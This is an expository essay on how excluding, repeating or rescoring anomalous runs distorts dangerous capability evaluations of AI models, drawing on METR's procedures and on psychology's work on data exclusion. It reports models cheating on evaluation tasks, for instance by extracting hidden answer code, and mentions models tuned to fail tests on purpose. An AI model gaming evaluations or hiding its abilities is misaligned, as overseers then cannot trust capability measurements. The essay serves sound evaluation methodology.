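# How leaving out anomalous runs distorts dangerous capability evaluations

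## What a dangerous capability evaluation is and how its runs go wrong

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, or help a person to do it. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, let it try each one several times and report how often it succeeds. The tasks stand in for acts too dangerous to carry out for real, such as breaking into a company's network or planning the production of a biological weapon. The aim is to find out what the model can do when someone tries to get its best performance. Evaluators use other tests to measure how it behaves in ordinary use.

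Some attempts go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the capability being tested. A server may crash, the model may refuse the task or find the answer key, or the grading program may mark a correct answer wrong. Someone then has to decide whether to count the attempt, and the published success rate depends on that decision.

### What the tests cover and what hangs on them

Evaluators most often test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, or do AI research without people. They worry about the last because a model that could improve its successors might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to check it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sorts cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. The institute's autonomy tasks include simplified versions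 of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers.

Developers also test their own models and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a release, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The best documented outside tester is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit. Its evaluations go back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and the list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* runs up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR did most of these evaluations in partnership with the developer and a few, such as those of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, with no company involvement. It takes no payment for the work, but companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

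Evaluation results matter because developers have tied decisions to them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, sets levels of capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards, the highest of which is "Critical". In November 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk step up from its predecessor. Seven months later METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement. The model had cheated so often in the main measurement that METR considered none of the resulting estimates robust, so it based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend.

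Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore takes judgment as well as a score. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the tasks were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still judged, from all the evidence it had, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Evaluators and developers can also interpret the same evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

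A few mishandled runs will therefore rarely determine on their own whether a model is released. They matter most when a score is close to a threshold, or when the rest of the evidence is confidential and outsiders can see only the score. The second situation is common. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

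### One evaluation from start to finish

The FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the organisation's best-known test, from first access to a model to the final estimate of its time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model has a predicted 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and estimated a time horizon of around 50 minutes for the leading models of that spring. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them while being timed, and a program grades the results.

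METR starts an evaluation by getting access to the model. For an unreleased model, it sets up access controls and debugs whatever is new in the developer's interface. For a model with public weights, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, since the tasks are private. The evaluation can go wrong even at this stage, because a badly hosted model may look like a weak one.

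The evaluator next needs a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, passes its actions to them and returns the results. A scaffold lets a language model, which only produces text by itself, edit files and run programs. METR chooses among several scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, by trying the model on a small development set of tasks. It also uses these tasks to make any changes needed to remove spurious failures, which are easy to fix and reveal little about the model's underlying ability.

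Evaluators call this stage elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools or training. METR gave the reasons for it in an older set of guidelines, written when GPT-4 served as a reference model. Someone who steals a model, or an employee of the company that made it, could modify it to perform better than it did in the test. Users of a widely available model will try many approaches that no tester thought of. And a developer could in principle have tuned a model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of the ability behind them. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by these guidelines when it wrote them, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

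The runs that count begin only after that. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from start to final score. METR uses a separate, larger test set for these runs so that tweaks fitted to the development tasks cannot inflate the result. It runs every task six times independently. In each run, the model works through many steps until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time.

Evaluators run each task several times because a model can behave differently each time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. A seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness, but evaluators also use "six seeds" loosely to mean six repeated runs of the same task.

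METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs, which fits an earlier suite of 170 tasks. The version that METR (2026) introduced last January has 228 tasks, which makes 1,368 runs at six per task. Only 31 of those tasks take a person eight hours or longer, so measurements at the upper end of the scale, where the newest models are, are based on 186 runs.

All the runs could in theory finish in about a day, but METR explains in its outline that it often has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Staff then use language models, keyword searches and manual review to look for signs of cheating in the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. They also check whether the model had enough tokens. Several people review the flagged runs and decide on any score changes, and a program then fits a curve of success against task length to the remaining runs. The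 process takes at least one to two weeks.

People use their judgement to decide what needs restarting, which runs look suspicious and which scores to change, and METR's outline does not mention hiding the scores from them while they do so. The automatic flags also have limits. In an experiment that METR (2026) described in a progress report, one model monitored another for signs that it was pursuing a second, unassigned task, and how well it detected them depended on the relative strength of the two models. Detecting cheating is a different problem, but if the same pattern holds, a monitor that is not upgraded will miss more cheating as the models under test improve.

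The tasks have also changed since METR wrote the outline. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's capability measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. When people grade the work instead of a program, it is harder to tell a doubtful run from a poor one, because the score is itself a matter of opinion.

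### Five kinds of anomalous run

An anomalous run is one whose score is in doubt because of a crash, a refusal, cheating, a grading fault or some other oddity. An ordinary failure, such as a wrong answer from a model that misunderstood a difficult technical concept, is not anomalous, because the test is meant to detect such failures. The examples below come from METR's elicitation guidelines, except the one on cheating, which comes from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

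- Infrastructure failures: someone sets the wrong token limit, and the run stops before the model has finished.
- Broken scaffolds: a bug in the scaffold cuts off part of the task instructions, so the model never sees them.
- Refusals and low effort: the model does part of the task and suggests that somebody else could complete the rest.
- Cheating: the model extracts hidden source code that details the expected answer.
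- Faulty tasks or graders: the automatic scoring is incorrect, or a file that the task requires is missing.

These categories are not sharply separated. Suppose a model is using a live service, and its session expires while it waits in a queue for computing time. METR classifies this as an infrastructure problem, but the delay mattered only because the task was sensitive to real time, so an evaluator could equally blame the task. Low effort is even harder to classify. A model that gives up with most of its token budget unused may have been able to continue, or it may have run out of ideas, and the transcript can look much the same either way.

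Some anomalous runs are hard to spot. A crash usually leaves an error message, but a truncated prompt produces a zero that looks like any other, and a successful cheat gets full marks. METR's guidelines suggest looking for odd patterns across repeated runs. On a task with a ten-point scale, for example, scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 should surprise the evaluator. They could mean that the environment sometimes crashes, that the instructions have two plausible readings, or that a lucky guess can earn most of the points.

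Which errors evaluators find also depends on which runs they read. Under the guidelines, they should read every test run that scored below the maximum and record why the model failed. This is a good way to find failures the model did not deserve, but it misses undeserved successes because runs with full marks aren't reviewed. A search for cheating can find those successes but misses the undeserved failures.

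### Keep, drop, repeat or rescore

An evaluator who finds an anomalous run can keep, drop, repeat or rescore it. Keeping it means letting the recorded score stand. Dropping it, also called exclusion, means leaving it out of the calculation, so that a task with six runs now has five. Repeating it means replacing it with a new attempt, usually after fixing whatever broke. Rescoring it means keeping the run but changing its score, as METR does when it finds that a model cheated and records the success as a failure.

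Real procedures mix these. When a failure is spurious, METR's guidelines let the evaluator fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the fault and continue from there, or count the run as a success. The way runs are treated can greatly change the result. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours with the cheating runs marked as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes.

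A treatment is discretionary when the evaluator chooses it once they can see the result, or under a rule loose enough to allow more than one choice. "Repeat runs affected by technical problems" is such a rule, because long runs often contain some technical problem and someone has to decide whether it affected the outcome. A stricter rule, such as "Repeat any run that ends in a server error before the model submits an answer", leaves little discretion.

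This can happen without bad faith. For example, the connection might drop for a few minutes in two runs of the same task. One run succeeds, so nobody has a reason to open its transcript. The other fails, so a conscientious reviewer reads the transcript, notices the dropped connection and orders a repeat. That decision is defensible, but only the failed run gets a second chance, and over a thousand runs such decisions can bias the measured success rate upward.

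METR recognised this danger early but guarded mainly against scores that are too low. Under its guidelines, discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat should not lower the total score, and a significantly lower score afterwards counts as evidence of gaming. Evaluators also need specific evidence of memorisation before they exclude a task on which the model did well. Both rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to make the model look weaker, which makes sense if the main fear is a developer anxious to pass. They offer much less protection against an evaluator who excludes or repeats doubtful failures one at a time, each for a good reason, until the model looks more capable than it is.

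## How leaving out runs changes the result

Leaving out runs does not bias the measured success rate if the excluded runs would have succeeded as often as the rest. For example, if a power cut wipes out half of an evaluator's runs and is equally likely to affect successes and failures, the measured rate becomes less precise but not biased. It becomes biased when successes are lost at a different rate from failures.

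### The arithmetic of selective exclusion

Let p be the true success rate, meaning the share of runs that would succeed if nothing broke and every score were right. Suppose the evaluator excludes a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures. The successes that remain make up p(1 − a) of all runs, and the remaining failures make up (1 − p)(1 − b). The success rate among the kept runs is therefore:

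kept rate = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Suppose a model has a true success rate of 30%, and an evaluator excludes 30% of its successes and 5% of its failures. Out of 1,000 runs, 210 of the 300 successes and 665 of the 700 failures remain. The success rate among the remaining runs is 210 out of 875, or 24%. If the evaluator instead excludes 5% of the successes and 30% of the failures, the rate is 285 out of 775, or 37%. If the evaluator excludes the same share of successes and failures, the rate equals the true rate however many runs are missing.

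The total number of exclusions is a poor guide to how much they distort the result. In the 24% case, the evaluator left out only 125 of 1,000 runs, yet the result fell by six points. The shares a and b determine the distortion, but nobody can observe them directly because they depend on what the lost runs would have done.

### Why the excluded runs are rarely typical

Long runs crash more often than short ones because every extra step is another chance for a server or network connection to fail. The agent is also more likely to fail the task in a long run. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared coding agents' successful and failed attempts to repair software. For two of the agents, failed attempts took 12.6% to 82.5% more steps than successful ones, depending on the agent and the set of tasks.

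In an invented example, a success takes 100 steps, a failure takes 182, and each step carries a 0.2% risk of a crash. Crashes then end 18% of the runs that would have succeeded and 31% of those that would have failed. If the evaluator drops the crashed runs, a true success rate of 30% is measured as about 34%. Losing 27% of all runs, as happens here, is plausible. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an account of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, filtered out roughly 27% of trials as infrastructure failures before analysing why agents fail.

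Anthropic's experiments on the same benchmark support the same conclusion. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that more generous computing resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of runs without clearly changing the success rate. Apparently, most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Runs that hit a time or token limit are even less typical. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out, and only 11.8% of timed-out runs pass. Dropping them would remove mostly failures, and the weakest agents would gain the most because they run out of time most often. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of runs used up their budget before producing any score, and a success rate calculated only on completed runs would leave them out.

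Missing runs can also be concentrated in one model. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) planned 1,980 runs for one of their experiments on tool-using agents and scored 1,786. Coverage, the share of planned runs that received a valid score, was 90%, but 184 of the 194 missing runs belonged to one model, Qwen3.8, which lost 46% of its runs to infrastructure failures. They reported that model's coverage but omitted its accuracy.

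Evaluators add their own bias because they look harder at results that surprise them. When they expect a model to fail, they check its successes for leaked answers or a broken grader but count its failures without reading them. In the formula, a is then large and b is close to zero. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an audit that examined only the successes among 960 runs by two models on a science benchmark. It judged that 331 of the 494 successes (67%) were illegitimate, mostly because the model had got at a source of the answers. Those runs shouldn't count as successes, but leaving them out, with a = 0.67 and b = 0, would cut the success rate from 51% to 26% while any failed runs in which the model had also cheated stayed in the total.

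Some runs game the evaluation and still fail. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checked both passing and failing runs and found gaming in each group. For one model, Sonnet, the rate was 20% among passes and 10.9% among failures, while for the other models it was higher among failures. Missing a gamed run that failed makes no difference if the evaluator scores gaming as failure, because the run already counts as one. It does matter if the evaluator drops gamed runs, because checking only the successes removes the gamed passes and leaves the gamed failures in, so the pass rate comes out lower than if both were dropped.

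The opposite habit, reviewing only the failed runs, raises the result. METR did this when it looked for broken tasks in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Removing seven problem tasks raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had looked only at failed runs, and it kept the lower figure as its main result.

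Excluding runs does not always distort the results. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) excluded some runs in which the simulated user, a stand-in for the person giving the agent instructions, had made a mistake. Putting those runs back moved no completion or trust rate by more than 0.8 points, and excluding every run with any such mistake moved none by more than 2 points. This is good evidence that the choice of exclusion rule hardly mattered there, but the comparison was possible only because the excluded runs still had scores.

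### Sixty runs and four answers

In this invented example, a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 30% of runs on a set of cyberattack tasks. In an evaluator's 60 runs, the model succeeds cleanly in 12 and fails cleanly in 33. The other 15 are anomalous: 6 crashes, 4 refusals, 3 cheats and 2 grading faults.

| Treatment of the 15 anomalous runs | Success rate | What it assumes | Direction of error |
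|---|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 12/60 = 20.0% | None would have succeeded | Too low, unless the assumption is true |
| Drop them all | 12/45 = 26.7% | They would have succeeded as often as the other 45 | Too low if they were better than the rest, too high if they were worse |
| Count all but the cheats as successes | 24/60 = 40.0% | Every crash, refusal and grading fault hid a success, and no cheat did | Usually too high |
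| Count them all as successes | 27/60 = 45.0% | All would have succeeded | Too high, unless the assumption is true |

The model is below the threshold under two of these treatments and above it under the other two. Dropping the anomalous runs is less neutral than it looks, because it gives the same result as assuming that 4 of the 15 would have succeeded (16 out of 60 is also 26.7%). If 6 of them would have succeeded, the model would reach the 30% threshold, so assumptions about two runs can change the decision about safeguards.

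Few evaluators would treat all 15 runs alike, because the unknown is different for each kind of anomaly. If a run crashed, evaluators don't know how it would have ended. If the model refused, they don't know whether it could have done the task, and if it cheated, they don't know whether it could have done the task without cheating. A grading fault is the easiest to settle, because someone can read the answer and mark it again.

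Sensible people can still end up on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose that two evaluators both drop the crashes, mark the cheats as failures and, on regrading, find that both misgraded answers were correct. One of them leaves the refusals as failures, on the grounds that the model did not do the task, and gets 14 out of 54, or 26%. The other counts the refusals as successes, on the grounds that someone who stole the model could train it to stop refusing. That gives 18 out of 54, or 33%. (The second evaluator is also assuming that a willing model would have succeeded every time, which is generous.)

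If a new attempt is as likely to crash as the original, repeating a run biases the result in much the same way as dropping it, because only attempts that don't crash count toward the total. Repeating only the runs that failed raises the result. Keeping the recorded score makes the result too low when a grader has marked right answers wrong, and too high when nobody has noticed cheating.

### Why keeping every run is no cure

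A simple rule against excluding any runs would have the advantage of removing the evaluator's discretion. But every crashed run would then need a score, and the usual choice is zero.

*SpatialBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can analyse biological data, counts crashed runs and missing results as failures. It calls this conservative because the policy penalises models that crash. That description is fair when the risk is overrating a model's usefulness. In a dangerous capability evaluation, however, the more serious mistake is usually to underrate the model, and the same policy makes that mistake more likely.

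If crashes happen at random and each crashed run counts as a failure, the measured success rate is p(1 − c), where p is the true rate and c is the share of all runs that crash. For example, if the true rate is 30% and 27% of runs crash, the measured rate is about 22%. Dropping the crashed runs would have given the right answer in this case.

Some crashes clearly provide no evidence about the model. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, analysed 746 failed trials and found that in 141 of them (19%) the equipment had broken down before the agent did anything. The analysis set these aside, along with 79 others whose records did not support a confident classification. Refusals raise a similar difficulty, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists scoring them as failures among the threats to an evaluation's credibility.

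Other benchmarks use the opposite convention. *Async-RBench* (2026) never counts a missing score as zero, and never excludes or repeats a run because of a low score. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) counts wrong output, timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures, but gives no score to a run interrupted by the infrastructure, which is continued or replaced with a new run. For the eight agents with three runs per task, the final panel included 768 scored runs, while 349 attempts went unscored because of infrastructure or grading problems. Runs were selected for the panel by completion time and run status, without regard to their scores.

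A rule like that prevents anyone from picking the results they like, but it does not make the lost attempts typical. Repeated failures of the connection to the model's provider ended 215 of the 349, and an attempt that needs more calls to the provider has more chances to end that way.

### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who doesn't know how the missing runs would have ended can still say how much they could matter. The method is to calculate the result twice, once with every unknown outcome as a failure and once with every one as a success. If s is the success rate among the scored runs and m is the share of runs with unknown outcomes, then:

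s(1 − m) ≤ success rate ≤ s(1 − m) + m

For the 60 invented runs, s is 26.7% and m is 25%, so the bounds are 20% and 45%. The bounds are always m apart. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, they would be about 10 points apart for all models combined and 46 points apart for Qwen3.8.

The economist Charles Manski (2026) explains the reasoning behind these bounds in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Without further assumptions, observed cases give no information about unobserved ones, so the success rate among the unobserved cases could be anything from 0 to 1. Researchers often get a single number by assuming that data are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it was. Dropping anomalous runs relies on this assumption, which Manski considers rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments.

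Adding runs does not reduce the error from exclusions if the same share of outcomes is still missing. If the invented example had 6,000 runs in the same proportions, the margin of error from chance on the 26.7% would shrink from about 13 points either way to about 1.3, but the worst-case bounds would stay at 20% and 45%. A large evaluation with many exclusions can therefore report a narrow confidence interval around a number that is far from the true value.

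Critics commonly object that such bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, held that view by 1977. Manski replies that the data support only a wide range, and that a researcher who wants a narrower one should state the extra assumptions it requires. This seems right for safety decisions. If the bounds fall entirely on one side of the threshold, the anomalous runs can't change the decision. If the bounds straddle it, evaluators have to argue about how to treat those runs, and the bounds show how much their choice could change the result.

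Sorting the missing runs by cause is one way to justify a narrower range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) sorted missing test results this way for a study of HIV in Malawi. It treated results as missing at random if they were missing because of careless record-keeping or because the person had moved away, and assumed nothing about the rest.

The evaluator can do the same with the 60 runs. If the 6 crashes were random, setting them aside leaves 54 runs, with bounds of 22% and 39%. Marking the 3 cheats as failures lowers the upper bound to 33%. If someone then regrades the two misgraded answers and both are wrong, the upper bound falls to 29.6%, just under the threshold, even if the model could have succeeded on every run it refused. Two hours of reading might settle a question that hundreds of new runs could not. The weak point is the assumption that the crashes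 were random, which the evaluator would have to defend with evidence from the logs.

### When one success changes the answer

Sometimes evaluators want to know whether the model has ever done the task. This is often the right question for cyberattacks, where an attacker may be able to try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a leading model that exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs. At a cost of $3.81 per run, an attacker could expect to pay about $224 for a success. Irregular, which builds such tests, argues that evaluators should regard a task like this as practically solved.

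A rate of 1.7% is about one success in 59 runs. If an evaluator had only one success and dropped it, they could no longer estimate the expected cost, which would otherwise be $224. They would instead report a likely limit of the model's capability, because that is how Irregular interprets a result with no successes. Irregular adds that evaluators who report no successes should say how much they spent before giving up.

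Some important findings rest on a handful of runs. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, reported that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If the institute had left out those three runs because of some anomaly, it would have reported no successes in seven attempts. The model failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, a later version completed both simulations, finishing the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

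Observing no successes never proves that the true success rate is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this point in the medical literature to a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand of the danger that doctors would assume a complication could not happen because nobody had seen it yet. An evaluator can instead calculate an upper bound on the rate. With no successes in 50 independent runs, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^50 = 0.05, which is 5.8%. A model with that true rate would still fail all 50 runs in one of every 20 such evaluations, on average. The usual shortcut, given as the "rule of three" in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which gives 6% here.

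Suppose the evaluator drops ten of the 50 runs and sees no successes in the other 40. The upper bound rises by only 1.4 points, to 7.2%. But that bound accounts only for chance in the 40 runs and assumes that the ten were no different from them. If the evaluator dropped the ten because they looked like suspiciously easy successes, and the suspicion was wrong, the true count is 10 successes in 50 runs. That rate of 20% is almost three times the stated upper bound.

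Counting every apparent success is no safer than leaving out anomalous ones, because a model that has never completed a task can be recorded as succeeding once if it exploits a faulty grader by luck. When successes are this rare, there are few enough for several people to read each one closely before anyone decides to leave it out.

### Who gains from which error

A developer selling a model gains from a high score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes capability benchmarks as deeply embedded in corporate marketing and used to attract customers and investors. When the same developer argues that the model is safe to release, it gains from a low score on the dangerous tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and mentions internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch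 date. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) claims that companies design their internal evaluations to confirm that a product is ready rather than to find as many failures as possible.

A company can face both incentives in the same week, with the same model and similar tasks. It can then treat a crashed run on a coding benchmark as an infrastructure fault, to be dropped or repeated, but count a crashed run on a hacking test as a failure. Each choice is defensible on its own. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that firms have more reason to influence a benchmark when more depends on its scores and when its design is easier to influence. It lists choosing which failure modes to exclude as one way of doing so.

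These arguments are about motive, and none documents a developer that dropped runs in order to pass. Outside evaluators have motives too. Manski remarks that science rewards strong and novel findings, and finding that a model crosses a danger threshold is a stronger result than finding that it probably doesn't.

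## What psychology and biomedicine learned about excluding data

Psychologists have been arguing about exclusions since the replication crisis of the early 2010s, when it became clear that many of their published findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes the best-known check, a large 2015 project. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one, and the effects were about half as large. Attention moved from fraud to the ordinary decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, including which data to leave out.

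### How ordinary choices produce false discoveries

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for defensible choices in collecting and analysing data that can change a result. Psychologists usually test for an effect by calculating a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if the effect did not exist. They call the result significant if the p-value is below 5%. When there is no effect, a researcher who fixes one analysis in advance will therefore still get a significant result, a false positive, about 5% of the time. Being able to choose among several analyses raises that rate, because each one is another chance to get a false positive.

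To measure how much this matters, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 random samples for each scenario, with 20 participants per group and no real difference between the groups. They ran a set of analyses on each sample and counted how often at least one was significant.

| Flexible choice | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Two outcome measures: test either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 participants per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
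| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender, or do neither | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

"False-Positive Psychology" did not simulate the exclusion of individual participants or trials. It listed exclusion among the common choices that could raise false-positive rates further, so its 61% false-positive rate is evidence about flexibility in general, not about exclusion. Two of the simulated choices resemble things evaluators do. Dropping a condition is like dropping a task, and adding participants until the result is significant is like ordering reruns until a score looks right. In a further simulation, a researcher who started with 10 participants per group and retested after adding each new participant per group, up to 50,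 found a false effect 22% of the time.

They also ran a real experiment to show how respectable the outcome can look. They had 34 students each listen to one of three songs, but wrote up only the 20 who had heard either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they reported that the Beatles song had made people almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). Without that adjustment, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33). The original write-up said nothing false about the procedure, but it left out the third song, the other measures and the repeated checks of the result.

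Their evidence on exclusion itself came from about 30 articles in one journal, which they read to see how psychologists treated reaction times. Some researchers discarded responses slower than 1,000 milliseconds, and others kept everything up to 5,000. None of these cut-offs was necessarily wrong, so researchers could justify almost any of them. Vankov (2023) later showed that even the same researchers, studying the same phenomenon, treat outliers differently from one study to the next.

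### Why a single analysis can be enough

Analysis choices can make a p-value misleading even when the researcher ran only one analysis, though many researchers cite that as a defense. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why in *The garden of forking paths*. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the analyst's choices, including exclusion rules. The p-value is valid if the analyst fixes φ beforehand, but not if the analyst tries many versions of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do something in between, written T(y; φ(y)), in which they run one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had been different. This affects the p-value because it describes what would happen across many imagined repetitions of the study, including those in which the researcher would have run a different analysis.

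One of Gelman and Loken's examples involves excluding questions from a questionnaire. A study reported that men with thicker arms were more opposed to redistributing wealth if they were well off. The effect was not significant among American participants on the questionnaire the researchers had used in Denmark. The researchers noticed that two of the questions were unreliable in the United States, and when they removed those questions, the effect became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that removing them may have made perfect sense. But the nonsignificant result gave the researchers a reason to look for unreliable questions that they would not otherwise have had.

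An evaluator is in the same position if they repeat a failed run because the connection dropped, but would not have checked the transcript had the run succeeded. Gelman and Loken add that the problem is small when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. A model that succeeds in nearly every run will look capable under any sensible exclusion rule.

### How many researchers decide exclusions after seeing the effect

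The most cited survey is *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012). It went by email to 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. It asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices, including "deciding whether to exclude data after looking at the impact of doing so". In the ordinary version, 38.2% admitted this.

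In a second version, John and colleagues gave respondents a reason to be honest by promising a donation to a charity each respondent chose. They said its size would depend on how truthful the answers were, as judged by a formula that compared people's answers about themselves with their guesses about everyone else. In this version, 43.4% admitted deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how that would affect the results, though the difference between versions could be due to chance (p = 0.06). They combined these admissions with respondents' guesses about their colleagues and estimated that a majority of research psychologists had done it.

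The survey does not show how often this changed a published conclusion. Someone who did it once, ten years earlier, counts the same as someone who does it in every study. In a smaller survey that asked 133 conference attendees about 25 practices, 64% of the admissions were to having used a practice only once or twice. Nearly two thirds of the psychologists invited to the main survey did not respond, and they may differ from those who did.

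People who admitted deciding exclusions this way rated their own conduct 1.61 on average, on a scale where 1 meant possibly defensible and 2 meant defensible. John and colleagues later asked respondents to judge the ten practices in general, whether or not they had engaged in them, and the ratings were much lower. People who decide on exclusions are apparently poor judges of their own reasons, so an evaluator's sincere belief that each exclusion was justified is weak evidence that it was.

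### What removing outliers does to a result

Psychologists often treat values more than two or three standard deviations from the mean as outliers and remove them, assuming they are probably errors. Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts simulated this practice in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the Type I error* (2014), using artificial and real test scores. With a short, difficult test and a cut-off of two standard deviations, the rate of Type I errors, or false positives, rose above 20%. Extreme scores on such a test are often genuine, and removing them makes the data look less variable than they are. The false-positive rate was highest when the simulated researchers could change the cut-off after seeing its effect, but a fixed cut-off also inflated it.

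André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, traced much of the damage from excluding outliers to applying the cut-off separately within each group. If one group's scores are slightly higher by chance, its cut-offs are higher too. They remove more of its low scores and fewer of its high scores than the other group's cut-offs would, which widens the chance difference. In simulations and a reanalysis of existing data, this practice produced false-positive rates as high as 43%. André recommended exclusion rules that ignore which group a value belongs to.

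That advice solves only part of the problem. In *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, Karch (2024) repeated the simulations with a real difference between the groups. A common cut-off now removed mostly high values from the higher group and mostly low values from the lower one, which made the groups look more alike. In one ordinary case, with normally distributed data and a cut-off of two standard deviations, the estimated difference was 18% too small, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only 56% of the time. In another case, the estimate was 16% too small at every sample size, and larger samples narrowed the intervals around it until they never contained the true difference.

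*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a commentary on André's paper, defends separate cut-offs in some cases, because the right rule depends on how the bad data arose. It points out that André's simulations left out the situation for which other researchers had recommended separate cut-offs, where a common cut-off would make selection bias worse.

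Evaluators face this problem when they discard unusually long runs as suspected infrastructure failures. With a separate limit for each model, a 40-minute run might count for one model and not for another, while a single limit for all models discards more runs from a model that is slow but working properly than from a fast one. No time limit avoids both problems, because a run's length is only indirect evidence that something broke, and much weaker evidence than an error message in the log.

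It is harder to establish how much harm outlier removal does in published research. Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors*, compared 92 psychology articles that reported removing outliers with 61 that reported removing nothing. They preregistered the prediction that the first group would have weaker evidence, more statistical errors and smaller samples, but found no significant difference on any of the three. However, in 41% of the articles that reported removing nothing, the stated sample size did not match the one implied by the statistical tests. Some of those researchers had probably excluded or lost data without saying so. The second group may therefore have included many articles with undisclosed exclusions.

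### Animals that disappear from experiments

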